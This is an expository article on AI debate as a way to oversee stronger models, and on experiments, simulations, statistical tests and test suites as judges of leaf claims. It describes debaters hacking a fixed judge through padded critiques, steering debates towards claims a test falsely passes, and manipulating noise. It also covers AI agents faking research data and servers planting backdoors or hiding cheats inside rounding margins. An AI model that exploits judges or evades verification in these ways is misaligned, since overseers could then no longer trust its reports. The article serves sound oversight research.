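# Experiments, simulations and statistical tests as judges of empirical claims in AI debate

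## What it means for a test to decide an AI debate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the winner gets a reward. As they argue, their disagreement should narrow from the whole question to one small claim that the judge can decide. Normally the judge decides it by reading and thinking. But when the claim is about how some part of the world behaves, someone could also test it, for example by running a program or doing an experiment, and use the result to pick the winner.

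### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems, the debaters. Both see the question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The scheme depends on a single claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and his co-authors treat whether this is true as a question to answer separately for each setting.

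"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. By then, the question for the judge has narrowed from climate, cost, beaches and taste to how long a passport takes.

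The possible arguments and counterarguments in a debate form a branching tree. A debate follows one path through the tree, and the *leaf claim* is the small claim at the end, on which the debaters still disagree after breaking everything else down. A single path can stand in for the whole tree because both debaters choose the route. If either had a better objection elsewhere, they would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a beginner can't say which moves were good but can count the score at the end. They also describe AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself, as a debate with the rules of Go as the judge. The idea of a mechanical judge was therefore there from the beginning, at least as an analogy, and the same paper explains how debaters could reduce a long computation to one step that a machine can run.

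Debate in this sense is a way of training systems, which can answer without debating once training is over. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes training one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model votes eight times on whether the solver is right. If the solver gets a fraction *r* of the votes, its reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Over many rounds the model shifts towards whatever wins votes, which is fine as long as the votes favour the truth.

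### Doubts about the judge

The evidence that debate helps human judges is only mildly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, both before and after reading a debate between two copies of a strong AI model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so people were still wrong more than two times in five after the debate. Initial accuracy was below 50% partly because the study recruited about half its judges from people with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy did not improve when people instead read a single adviser's case for one side. Weaker AI models had mixed results as judges. With no beliefs planted beforehand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading the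 debates, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Judges also respond to things unrelated to who is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people debates about detective stories with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding padding or jargon. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was accusing the right person. This figure applies only to rewrites chosen because they had already swayed at least one AI judge, and detective stories are very different from laboratory reports. Speaking order also made a difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and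 41% when it spoke second.

Training makes this worse, because debaters can learn to exploit a fixed weakness in a fixed judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Word limits fixed this, and debate then resisted this sort of exploitation much better than training a lone solver against the same judge. But Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to a hacked judge by default.

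*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) reports on a New York University study in which students judged debates for several hours a week over several months. With this much practice, they reached about 84% accuracy and were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

In the planned uses of debate, some disputed claims are empirical, so a patient reader can't settle them by checking the logic line by line. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting.) The agent receives a question, works alone in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours, replacing a week or two of human labour, and returns something like a research paper. It might sabotage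 the research by faking its experimental data, running a misleading set-up or slipping a bug into the code. Debate is supposed to train the agent not to do this, and each debate ends with a human judging the last sub-problem. Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. Buhl's team expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

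A faked result is an especially bad leaf claim for a human reader, who cannot tell from a table of numbers whether anyone ran the experiment. Irving and colleagues made a general version of this point in 2018. They argued that debaters can reveal pieces of evidence too big for the judge to take in whole, but only if the revealed piece cannot itself be a lie, and that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. Rerunning the experiment is a way to show the judge the actual result. Liu and colleagues' data point weakly in the same direction. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. But the judges chose their own reasons, so this correlation doesn't establish that pointing judges at evidence would make them more accurate.

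### Where a test fits in

The theory of debate already has a slot for tests, though its authors built the slot for people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse debates about computations that depend on an *oracle*. An oracle is a black box that answers a query in one step. Formally it is a function

$$\mathcal{O} : \{0,1\}^l \to \{0,1\},$$

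which takes a question written as a string of *l* bits and returns a single bit, yes or no. For language models, they let the oracle stand for human judgment together with any other outside feedback that arrives as a black box, and their examples are search results, observations from a camera or sensor, and the outputs of API calls (requests that one program sends to another). A sensor reading is a measurement, and an API call can start a program. Nothing in the definition stops the box from holding a simulator or a laboratory.

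Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, the judge needs only a fixed number of oracle answers, however long the disputed computation is. This saves hours of reading if the oracle is a person, and it may determine whether the method is practical at all if the oracle is an experiment that takes three weeks.

This approach is not ready to use, for two reasons. First, in the training procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the judge's queries still go to human raters. Their definition allows tests instead, but they did not try them. Second, the theory assumes that the debaters can consult the oracle too. That is reasonable when the oracle is human judgment, since a language model has read a vast amount of human opinion and can guess what a rater will think. The result of an experiment that nobody has run is harder to guess, so an honest debater may rely on a claim it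 has good reason to believe and lose when the result contradicts it.

Call whatever decides the leaf claim the *verifier*. A person can be one. Four other sorts matter here.

The test that takes the least effort is *running a program*. If the debaters disagree about whether a function returns the right date for a list of inputs, someone runs the function on those inputs. In Bowman's version of debate, debaters had to back factual claims with evidence, which could be code that the judge runs.

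*Running a simulation* also means running a program, but its output represents something outside the computer. For example, a verifier could test the claim that one robot controller picks up cups more reliably than another by trying both in a virtual kitchen. How well this tests the claim depends on simulator fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator's results match the part of the world that the claim is about.

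A *physical experiment* acts on that part of the world directly, for example by heating the powders and measuring what comes out of the furnace. It costs more and takes longer, and instruments have faults of their own.

A *statistical test* checks whether a pattern in data is stronger than chance alone would readily produce. If patients on a drug recovered two days sooner on average, the test calculates how likely a gap at least that large would be if the drug had no effect. In practice these verifiers are used in sequence, with an experiment producing the data, a program cleaning them and a statistical test giving the verdict.

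Debate can still be useful when a test is available, because the test usually settles a narrow claim reached during the debate (a leaf) and not the original question (the root). For example, no instrument measures whether a research paper is sound, but a machine can rerun an experiment and check whether the third row of the paper's table comes out the same. The debate narrows the first question to the second, though many questions never lead to a leaf that a test can settle. If a test could settle the root, there would be little reason to debate. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about their own mathematics problems, where an automatic checker can compare each final answer with a reference answer. They used the checker only to measure progress and to train a comparison model, and they note that anyone who had such labels for a real task would just train on them.

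### Two gaps

Every one of these verifiers leaves two gaps between its result and the leaf claim, and they need different remedies.

One question is whether the test measures what the claim says. The answer checker compares only final answers, so it passes a solution that reaches the right number through a broken argument. Even when it makes no errors, it can settle the leaf claim "the answer is 42" but not "this solution is correct". Liu and colleagues mention the same problem with automatic verifiers used in training, which can accept outputs that miss the intended task. Other tests have similar gaps. A program run covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and a virtual kitchen with no wet cups doesn't test whether the robot can handle them. If the patients who took a drug were younger to begin with, as they may have been, a difference in outcomes could be due to age rather than the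 drug.

The other gap is error in the test's own result. A thermometer may read two degrees high, a simulation may have an unlucky random start, or a sample of forty patients may differ from the next forty. More data or a better instrument will narrow this gap, but not the mismatch between test and claim. Even a thousand runs in the virtual kitchen won't test what happens with a wet cup, because the simulation doesn't include one.

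Closing the mismatch between a test and a claim generally takes judgment, because someone has to decide that the test bears on the claim. Debaters can disagree about that decision, often with no further test to settle it. So a test shifts some of the human judge's work to deciding whether the test is relevant, and probably reduces the total, but doesn't eliminate it.

### What a pass is worth

The second gap can be quantified, at least for statistical tests. A *false pass* (Type I error) happens when the test upholds a false claim. A *false fail* (Type II error) happens when the test does not uphold a true claim. *Power* is the probability that the test upholds a true claim, so a test with 80% power has a 20% rate of false fails. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power and a 5% rate of false passes, and Carro and colleagues used these figures to decide how many people their study needed.

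Suppose a debate has come down to the leaf claim that a new training method makes a coding agent cheat less. Most such ideas fail, so before the test the judge gives the claim a 10% chance of being true. If the claim passes the test, how strongly should the judge believe it?

Imagine a thousand claims of this kind. A hundred are true, and 80 of those pass. Nine hundred are false, and 5% of those, which is 45, pass as well. That makes 125 passes, of which 80 are deserved:

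$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 0.64.$$

The pass raises the probability of the claim from 10% to 64%. That is strong evidence but not proof, since more than a third of the passes are false. People often misread a 5% false-pass rate as 95% confidence in the claim. With a prior of 50%, the same pass would raise the probability to about 94%. A fail lowers it from 10% to about 2%.

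The obvious remedy is to test again. If the second test uses fresh data and errs independently of the first, a second pass raises the probability that the claim is true to about 97%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on the same effect when they let the oracle be noisy. Each answer is an independent draw, so repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome reduces the error. Both methods depend on that independence. If the script that counts cheating misses one common way of cheating, it will miss it on the second run too, so if that flaw caused the first pass, a second pass adds no evidence for the claim.

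The 64% also applies only to the statement that the test measured. Suppose the leaf claim was about the agent's real work, and the measured drop in cheating has a three-in-four chance of carrying over to that work. Then, even though the test went well, the judge's confidence in the leaf claim falls to 48%, back to roughly a coin flip.

A debater that defends a true claim wins 80% of the time under this test, and one that defends a false claim wins 5% of the time, so training rewards honesty on average even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include a similar requirement in their definition of a working debate. Whatever the dishonest side does, the judge must say yes more than half the time when the right answer is yes, and less than half the time when it is no. A test with 40% power would not meet this requirement. A debater that kept defending true claims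 would lose most of its debates, and training would push it towards denying true claims.

Debaters influence which claim gets tested, so claims don't reach the test more or less at random, as even the more favourable calculation assumes. A debater that has learned which kinds of false claim a particular test tends to pass can steer the debate towards them, and the rate of false passes on those claims may be far above 5%.

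## Long computations reduced to one step that a machine can run

Debaters have less room to steer towards a convenient leaf claim when they disagree about what a program outputs. Each step of a run follows from the step before, so a simple procedure can trace a false claim about the result back to a false claim about one step, and the verifier only has to run that step. Irving and colleagues described this procedure in 2018. It works well for programs without randomness, and engineers have built working systems on the same idea. It fails when steps are random, and fixing it can take a lot of extra work.

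### Halving the disagreement

Suppose Alice claims to know how a long simulation ends, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice has to give the state at the midpoint as well as the end state. Bob says which half contains the error. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks a half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the verifier runs.

Suppose a program starts with 1 and doubles it eight times. The right answer is 256, but Alice claims 260. She correctly says the number after four doublings is 16, so Bob points to the second half. She then gives the correct number after six doublings, 64, and Bob again points to the second half of the remaining steps. After she correctly gives 128 for the seventh doubling, the only step left to check is her claim that twice 128 is 260, which the verifier can reject with one multiplication. If Alice had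 lied earlier, say by giving 17 as the number after four doublings, Bob would have pointed to the first half and the verifier would have found an error there.

If Alice's account is wrong, Bob can always find a wrong half, because two right halves would make the whole right. If Alice is honest, both halves are right at every stage, so it doesn't matter which one Bob attacks. Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so a simulation of 2<sup>20</sup> steps (just over a million) takes 20 rounds, and one of a billion steps takes about 30.

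The debaters do most of the computation. Bob can only name the wrong half if he knows the correct state at the midpoint, which generally means running the simulation himself. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later showed that the honest debater needs little more computation than one run of the simulation, even against an opponent with no limits. They also give a one-round version, in which Alice writes out the entire run, Bob names the faulty step, and the verifier looks up only that step. In either version, the verdict covers only what the simulator outputs, not whether the simulator matches the world.

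### When Alice can choose the noise

The procedure requires every state to have exactly one correct successor. Irving and colleagues point out that it fails when the steps are random, because a dishonest Alice can choose the noise.

Suppose the simulation flips a fair coin 100 times and Alice claims that it landed heads every time. Whichever half Bob picks at each step, the debate ends at a claim that one flip landed heads. The verifier can't reject this claim, because a fair coin often lands heads. But the probability of the whole sequence is 2<sup>-100</sup>, about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. In a traffic simulation, Alice could similarly make a safe junction look deadly by giving every driver a slow but possible reaction time.

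One solution is to fix the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices) as part of the question. Then there is only one correct run, so halving works again. Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play this version, especially if the simulation is chaotic. An experienced forecaster may know roughly how traffic behaves at a junction without being able to say where each car is at a particular step under a particular seed.

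They consider two other responses. Bob could point to a quantity that behaves implausibly over the run, such as a count of heads that never drifts back towards half, but they don't believe such a quantity exists in general. He could also produce a second plausible run that ends differently. That would show that one run can't settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could do the same against a typical run. They leave the problem open.

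Averages cause a milder difficulty. If Alice states the mean of a million measurements, Bob can't refute it by pointing at one of them. She has to state the means of two halves of the data, then of two quarters, and so on down to a single measurement. So even a very simple statistical claim needs a debate whose length grows at least logarithmically with the amount of data, which means about 20 rounds here. The judge also needs some way to understand which subset is being discussed at each point, and the debaters have to compute a new statistic for each subset.

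### Randomness that neither side controls

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' repair is to have both sides generate the randomness instead of Alice alone. Before each random step, Alice states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Each side then supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the next bit is 1 if the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability. If Alice has said 0.7 and the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43, which becomes 0.43, so the bit is 1. If either side picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other side does.

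Alice can still lie about the probability, so Bob may stop the debate at any step and challenge the number she gave. The verifier then repeats that step many times and compares the observed frequency with her number. In the coin example, if Alice says 0.5, she gets heads about half the time and can't produce her 100 heads. If she says 0.99, Bob challenges her, and the verifier flips the coin repeatedly to check that number.

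The same procedure covers steps that consult the oracle, the black box that may stand for a human judgment or a measurement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If the other debater challenges this, raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75%. If the oracle were an experiment, someone would have to run it repeatedly.

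Alice can still lie about every probability by an amount too small for the verifier to detect, and over a long computation these lies may add up. Suppose a program answers yes only if 1,000 checks all pass. If every check is certain to pass, the program always answers yes. Lowering each check's probability of passing to 0.999 reduces the chance of a yes to 37%.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the computation is not too sensitive, which they state as a Lipschitz condition. Let *M* be the program and let $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{O}'$ be the true oracle and any slightly wrong one. The program is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every input *x*,

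$$\left|P[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x)=1]-P[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x)=1]\right| < K \cdot \sup_z \left|P[\mathcal{O}(z)=1]-P[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\right|.$$

The right-hand side contains the largest error in any single oracle probability, and *K* measures how much the program can magnify that error. *K* is about 1 for a program that queries the oracle once and returns the answer, and about 1,000 for the program with 1,000 checks. Under this condition, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and the number of oracle queries the verifier needs grows with *K*<sup>2</sup> but doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

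### The price of a challenge

The square comes from the statistics of repeated trials. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability *p*. If $\hat p$ is the frequency in *n* independent runs, then

$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which gives $n \ge \ln(40)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Estimating a probability to within 0.1 therefore takes about 185 runs, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400. If each run is a one-second program, the two estimates take about three minutes and five hours. If each run is a day-long laboratory experiment, they take about half a year and half a century.

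The verifier saves less work when *K* is large. Suppose the final probability may be off by at most 0.1. With *K* = 1, each stated probability can also be off by 0.1, but with *K* = 10 it must be right to within 0.01. Checking a probability ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many runs. For a computation of a million steps, a *K* of 1,000 eliminates the saving, because *K*<sup>2</sup> is also a million.

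The constants in the published protocol are much larger than these round numbers. With *K* = 1, the verifier draws about 20 million samples to decide one challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a looser bound than Hoeffding's, but even Hoeffding's would require about 3.3 million, because their proof keeps every error very small. A practical version could probably use far fewer. Still, "a constant number of queries" means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, and it may be too large for physical experiments.

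Sampling does help with averages. If the measurements all lie between 0 and 1, the mean of 185 chosen at random is within 0.1 of the overall mean with 95% confidence, whether there are a thousand measurements or a billion. Such a sample replaces the 20-round debate when a rough answer is enough, provided neither debater picks it.

### Why it takes two debaters

The verifier doesn't need Bob for ordinary computations. A theorem from around 1990, IP = PSPACE, implies that one untrusted prover can convince a fast verifier of the result of any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The verifier asks random questions that a liar would almost certainly get wrong. Creating these questions involves rewriting the computation as algebra, which requires the verifier to know what every step does.

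A black box can't be rewritten as algebra, because people can only query it and record the answer. Debate still works when computations may consult arbitrary black boxes, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false in that setting.

Suppose a computation reads a million yes-or-no sensors and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so that changing any one reading changes the answer. If a lone prover lies about one sensor, a verifier that spot-checks a hundred of them will almost certainly miss the lie. A rival who has also seen the readings can name the false one, and the verifier then checks only that sensor.

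Using a rival requires trusting that at least one debater is honest and about as capable as the other. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic and look for computations where one prover is enough. Their main case is a *robust* computation, whose output stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A majority vote with a clear margin is robust, but a test of whether the number of yes votes is odd or even is not, because one wrong answer changes the result. The prover runs the whole computation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to all the oracle's answers. It then proves that those answers lead to the claimed result, and the verifier checks 2/ε of them, chosen at random, against the oracle (40 queries if ε is 5%). If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, and the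 chance that the random checks miss them all is at most 1/e<sup>2</sup>, or about 14%.

The other case needs only one query, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can evaluate even at points that don't correspond to any ordinary question. A database can be converted into this form, but it's hard to see how a physical system such as a furnace could be.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for cryptography by using the verifier's control over the machine that runs the prover. The verifier can save a snapshot of the prover, ask a question, restore the snapshot and ask another, so the prover can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. This works only if the prover can't store information anywhere that survives the rewind. The computation must again be robust, and the verifier generally has to process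 the computation's full description once in advance.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on majority votes among guesses about a handwritten digit, each made by a weak classifier that sees six pixels. As the number of guesses rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. However, they had selected images with fairly robust votes, and they concede that for a plain majority the verifier could have sampled about as many guesses itself, without a prover. The prover still needed all 67 million answers in the largest test, which the program looked up in a table in a fraction of a second. If the answers were experimental results, somebody would have to run the experiments or predict the results accurately.

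For empirical disputes, I expect robustness to be the hardest condition to meet. An average over hundreds of similar trials may well be robust, but an argument that depends on one measurement among thousands is not. Both papers also model the oracle as a fixed function, so a noisy experiment fits only if its results are averaged first. Chen and colleagues list experimental validation of their protocols as future work.

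### Refereed delegation

Halving has a practical relative in cloud computing. In *refereed delegation*, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed in 2011, a client with a weak computer pays two or more servers to run the same program. If they return the same output, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the client, searches for the first step at which they started from the same state and ended in different ones, and runs that step. The client gets the right answer if at least one server is honest. (*Refereed Learning* (2025) applies a similar arrangement to learning.)

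*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to machine learning. The disputed claim is that a given model is the output of a given training program. A server might have stopped training early to save work, or maliciously planted a backdoor. This resembles the faked research that Buhl and her co-authors worry about in their safety case. The client fixes the data, the starting weights and the program in advance, so the servers can't choose the test.

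The state of a large model takes up gigabytes, so the servers exchange hashes, short fingerprints that change if anything in the state changes. Hashing a state takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, so the servers save only occasional checkpoints. After a disagreement, they rerun the training between the last matching checkpoint and the first differing one, saving checkpoints closer together, and repeat this until they have narrowed the disagreement to a single training step. With 20 checkpoints in each round, they repeat less than 6% of the training. They then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, where their results differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

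This assumes that two honest servers get exactly the same numbers, which ordinary chips don't guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives −100,000,000, because the format can't store −99,999,999 exactly, and the total comes to 0. Different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest servers could report different hashes. The referee would then rule against whichever server rounded differently from the referee's own machine, a false fail caused entirely by the hardware.

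Arun and colleagues remove the problem with a software library that forces every chip to perform the additions in the same order. The library slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, and running and training a model with a billion parameters by around 60%. At least two servers each do all the work, so the method takes more than twice as much computation as a single run, though they estimate less than ten times as much. Cryptographic proofs need only one server but take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original task. These figures come from Arun and colleagues, several of whom work at Gensyn, a company with an interest in the method. If every server is dishonest, the client still accepts a wrong result.

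*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute to one operation in much the same way, but tolerates rounding differences by accepting any result within an error margin. This adds only about 0.3% to the running time of an 8-billion-parameter model, but a cheating server can hide changes inside the margin. When the margin was the worst rounding error that the arithmetic standard allows, up to 2.4% of the paper's attacks on that model succeeded. When the margin was set from differences measured between real chips, which were 100 to 1,000 times smaller for language models of this type, no attack succeeded and no honest result failed. This tighter check relies on a small committee to vote on whether the result falls within the margin, and most of its members have to be honest.

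## Software disputes decided by test suites

Refereed delegation settles whether a server ran a given program faithfully, but most disputes about software are about whether the program itself is correct or has a bug. People usually decide this by running the program on some inputs and comparing its outputs with the right ones. This takes little time or computation, but a correct program must give the right output for every input it might receive, and a test suite contains only a few of those inputs.

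### What one run can settle

In a contest problem called "Construct a tree", a program receives two whole numbers, *n* and *s*. It must join *n* points into a rooted tree whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if that is impossible. (A point's subtree consists of the point and everything that branches off below it.) The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from attaching all the other points directly to the root, giving one subtree of size *n* and *n* − 1 subtrees of size 1. One AI model wrote a program that rejects a total as too small only when *s* is less than *n*. Given three points and a total of 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose total is 5, the minimum for three points.

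That input proves the program wrong. Proving it right by testing would have required trying every input, which for a function of two 32-bit numbers would take nearly 600 years at a billion runs a second. Random testing gives weaker assurance. If a program passes on 300 random inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of inputs drawn in the same way. But a serious bug can affect less than 1% of inputs. For trees of 1,000 points, the faulty check gives the wrong answer for 999 of the 500,500 totals from 1 to the maximum, so ten totals chosen at random would miss all of them 98% of the time.

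Anyone who reads the check and works out the true minimum can immediately find an input that fails. Bugs are a good subject for debate because the critic searches for the failing input and the verifier only has to run the program once. The debaters must still agree on what the program should have printed. In the tree problem, they can calculate this. If the task description is vague, they may agree on what the program printed but disagree about whether it is right. The leaf claim is then about what the description means, which running the program can't settle.

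Contest organisers and coding benchmark makers usually rely on *hidden tests*, which they write in advance and don't show to the programmer. A programmer who could see the tests could write a program that handles only those inputs. In a debate, hidden tests also have the advantage that neither debater picks them. Their weakness is that the test writer hasn't seen the program and so can't target its particular mistakes.

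### Debates about code that the judge did not run

The faulty tree program comes from an experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A weaker AI model decided each debate from the transcript, without running the program, and the researchers used hidden tests to check its verdicts.

In each debate, one copy of a strong model (the proposer) wrote an answer, and another copy (the critic) agreed or disagreed with it. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge ruled the answer correct or incorrect. The comparison was *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+, a collection of contest problems with extra tests written by language models, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a solver infers a rule from a few example grids of coloured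 cells and applies it to a new grid. An answer counts only if it matches the hidden grid in every cell, so a wrong answer can't pass the way a faulty program can when no test covers the inputs it fails on.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. For correct programs,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct programs passed}}{2 \times \text{correct programs passed} + \text{false passes} + \text{false fails}}.$$

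The score for incorrect programs is calculated the same way, but it counts incorrect programs rejected instead of correct programs passed. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74% of programs are correct, a judge that passes every program is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.43 because its score for incorrect programs is zero.

Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own. (The numbers in the names of the Qwen and gpt-oss models give their size in billions of parameters.)

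| Debater / judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
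| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge passed fewer wrong programs. With the larger Qwen models, about a quarter of the programs were wrong. The judge passed roughly 60% of these after consultancy and about a third after debate. It rejected correct programs about as often after debate as after consultancy.

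Only one of the three code pairings improved, and the size of its gain depended on the judge's instructions and on which model was the judge. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, the gain fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better after consultancy, while its results after debate barely changed. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more dependable figure. When they replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 with the simpler ones, and the 1.9-point gain could be due to chance.

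Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give two conditions to explain why only some pairings gained from a critic. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no advantage over the unaided judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because the two conditions failed together, it is unclear from five pairings which matters more, or whether both are signs of a more capable model. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain-language account of the same work, they recommend measuring the critic's advantage and the judge's checking on a small set of answers with known labels before relying on debate.

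Later speeches made almost no difference. In the three pairings that improved, the judge did about as well when it saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement as when it saw the whole debate, and it reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems. One good objection, if someone checks it, may therefore be enough for a debate about code.

### Published test cases and invented traces

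Without the critic, the judge passed the faulty tree program. It traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, all of which came out right. After the critic had pointed to the true minimum, the judge worked through three points and a total of 3 and rejected the program. (The hidden tests agreed, since the program passed only four out of ten.)

The judge's first attempt is typical of how false passes happened. In 35% to 70% of the false passes on code, depending on the pairing, the judge checked only test cases that the proposer or critic had published in the transcript. A debater with a faulty program has an incentive to publish inputs on which it works, so these checks are weak evidence that it works on other inputs. The range is rough because a single AI model labelled only about 20 transcripts for each type of verdict, and no human checked the labels.

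The other weakness was in tracing the code, which means following a program line by line and writing down the value of each variable. A language model can make mistakes when it does this without running the program. Critics wrongly objected to correct answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, compared with 0.8% to 1.7% of the puzzle debates. In the code transcripts that the labelling model reviewed, 65% to 85% of these false objections rested on an invented trace. One critic left out a line that updates a counter and concluded that the program prints −1, when it prints the expected 3. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Such a trace looks plausible to a judge who isn't running the code. Wrong objections to the puzzle answers were harder to make convincing, probably because the judge could compare them with several worked examples.

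Judges also invented execution traces. In one gpt-oss debate, the program prints 4 when the input is 0, but the right answer is 1. The critic named this input, though it wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge then drew up a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for 0 that isn't in the code, and it passed the program with 99% confidence. Running the program on that input would have shown the 4, and the critic would have won despite its mistake, since the input it named was enough.

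Running the code would stop both sides from making up outputs, but a judge that runs only the published cases would still be limited to inputs the debaters chose. The judge also needs tests from another source or a critic that looks hard for failures.

Tests were also cheaper than debate in this study. Once the proposer had written its program, a debate with the larger Qwen models took about five and a half minutes and cost 6 cents, and the judge was still wrong on 12% of problems. Contest programs normally have to finish within seconds. The most expensive debates, between copies of Claude Opus about puzzles, took around 25 minutes and cost $1.55 each. Debate on code is still worth studying because researchers can check the judge's verdicts against tests, which helps them predict how well debate will work on research plans and other work for which no tests exist.

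### Earlier attempts

The judges in an older project had an even greater handicap. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program chose between two possible outputs of a short function, while two AI models each argued for one. Running the function once would have settled each question, but the researchers didn't allow this and gave the judges a search engine instead, because they wanted to imitate people supervising an AI that understands far more than they do.

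Judges were right in eight of ten debates in each pilot, and in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second. With so few trials, these differences mean little. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot concerned the same function, which looks as if it converts numbers to another base. In the version printed in the postmortem, the function subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returns 222 instead of the correct 22. The name and structure of a piece of code can easily mislead a reader about what it does, and running the code shows what it actually does.

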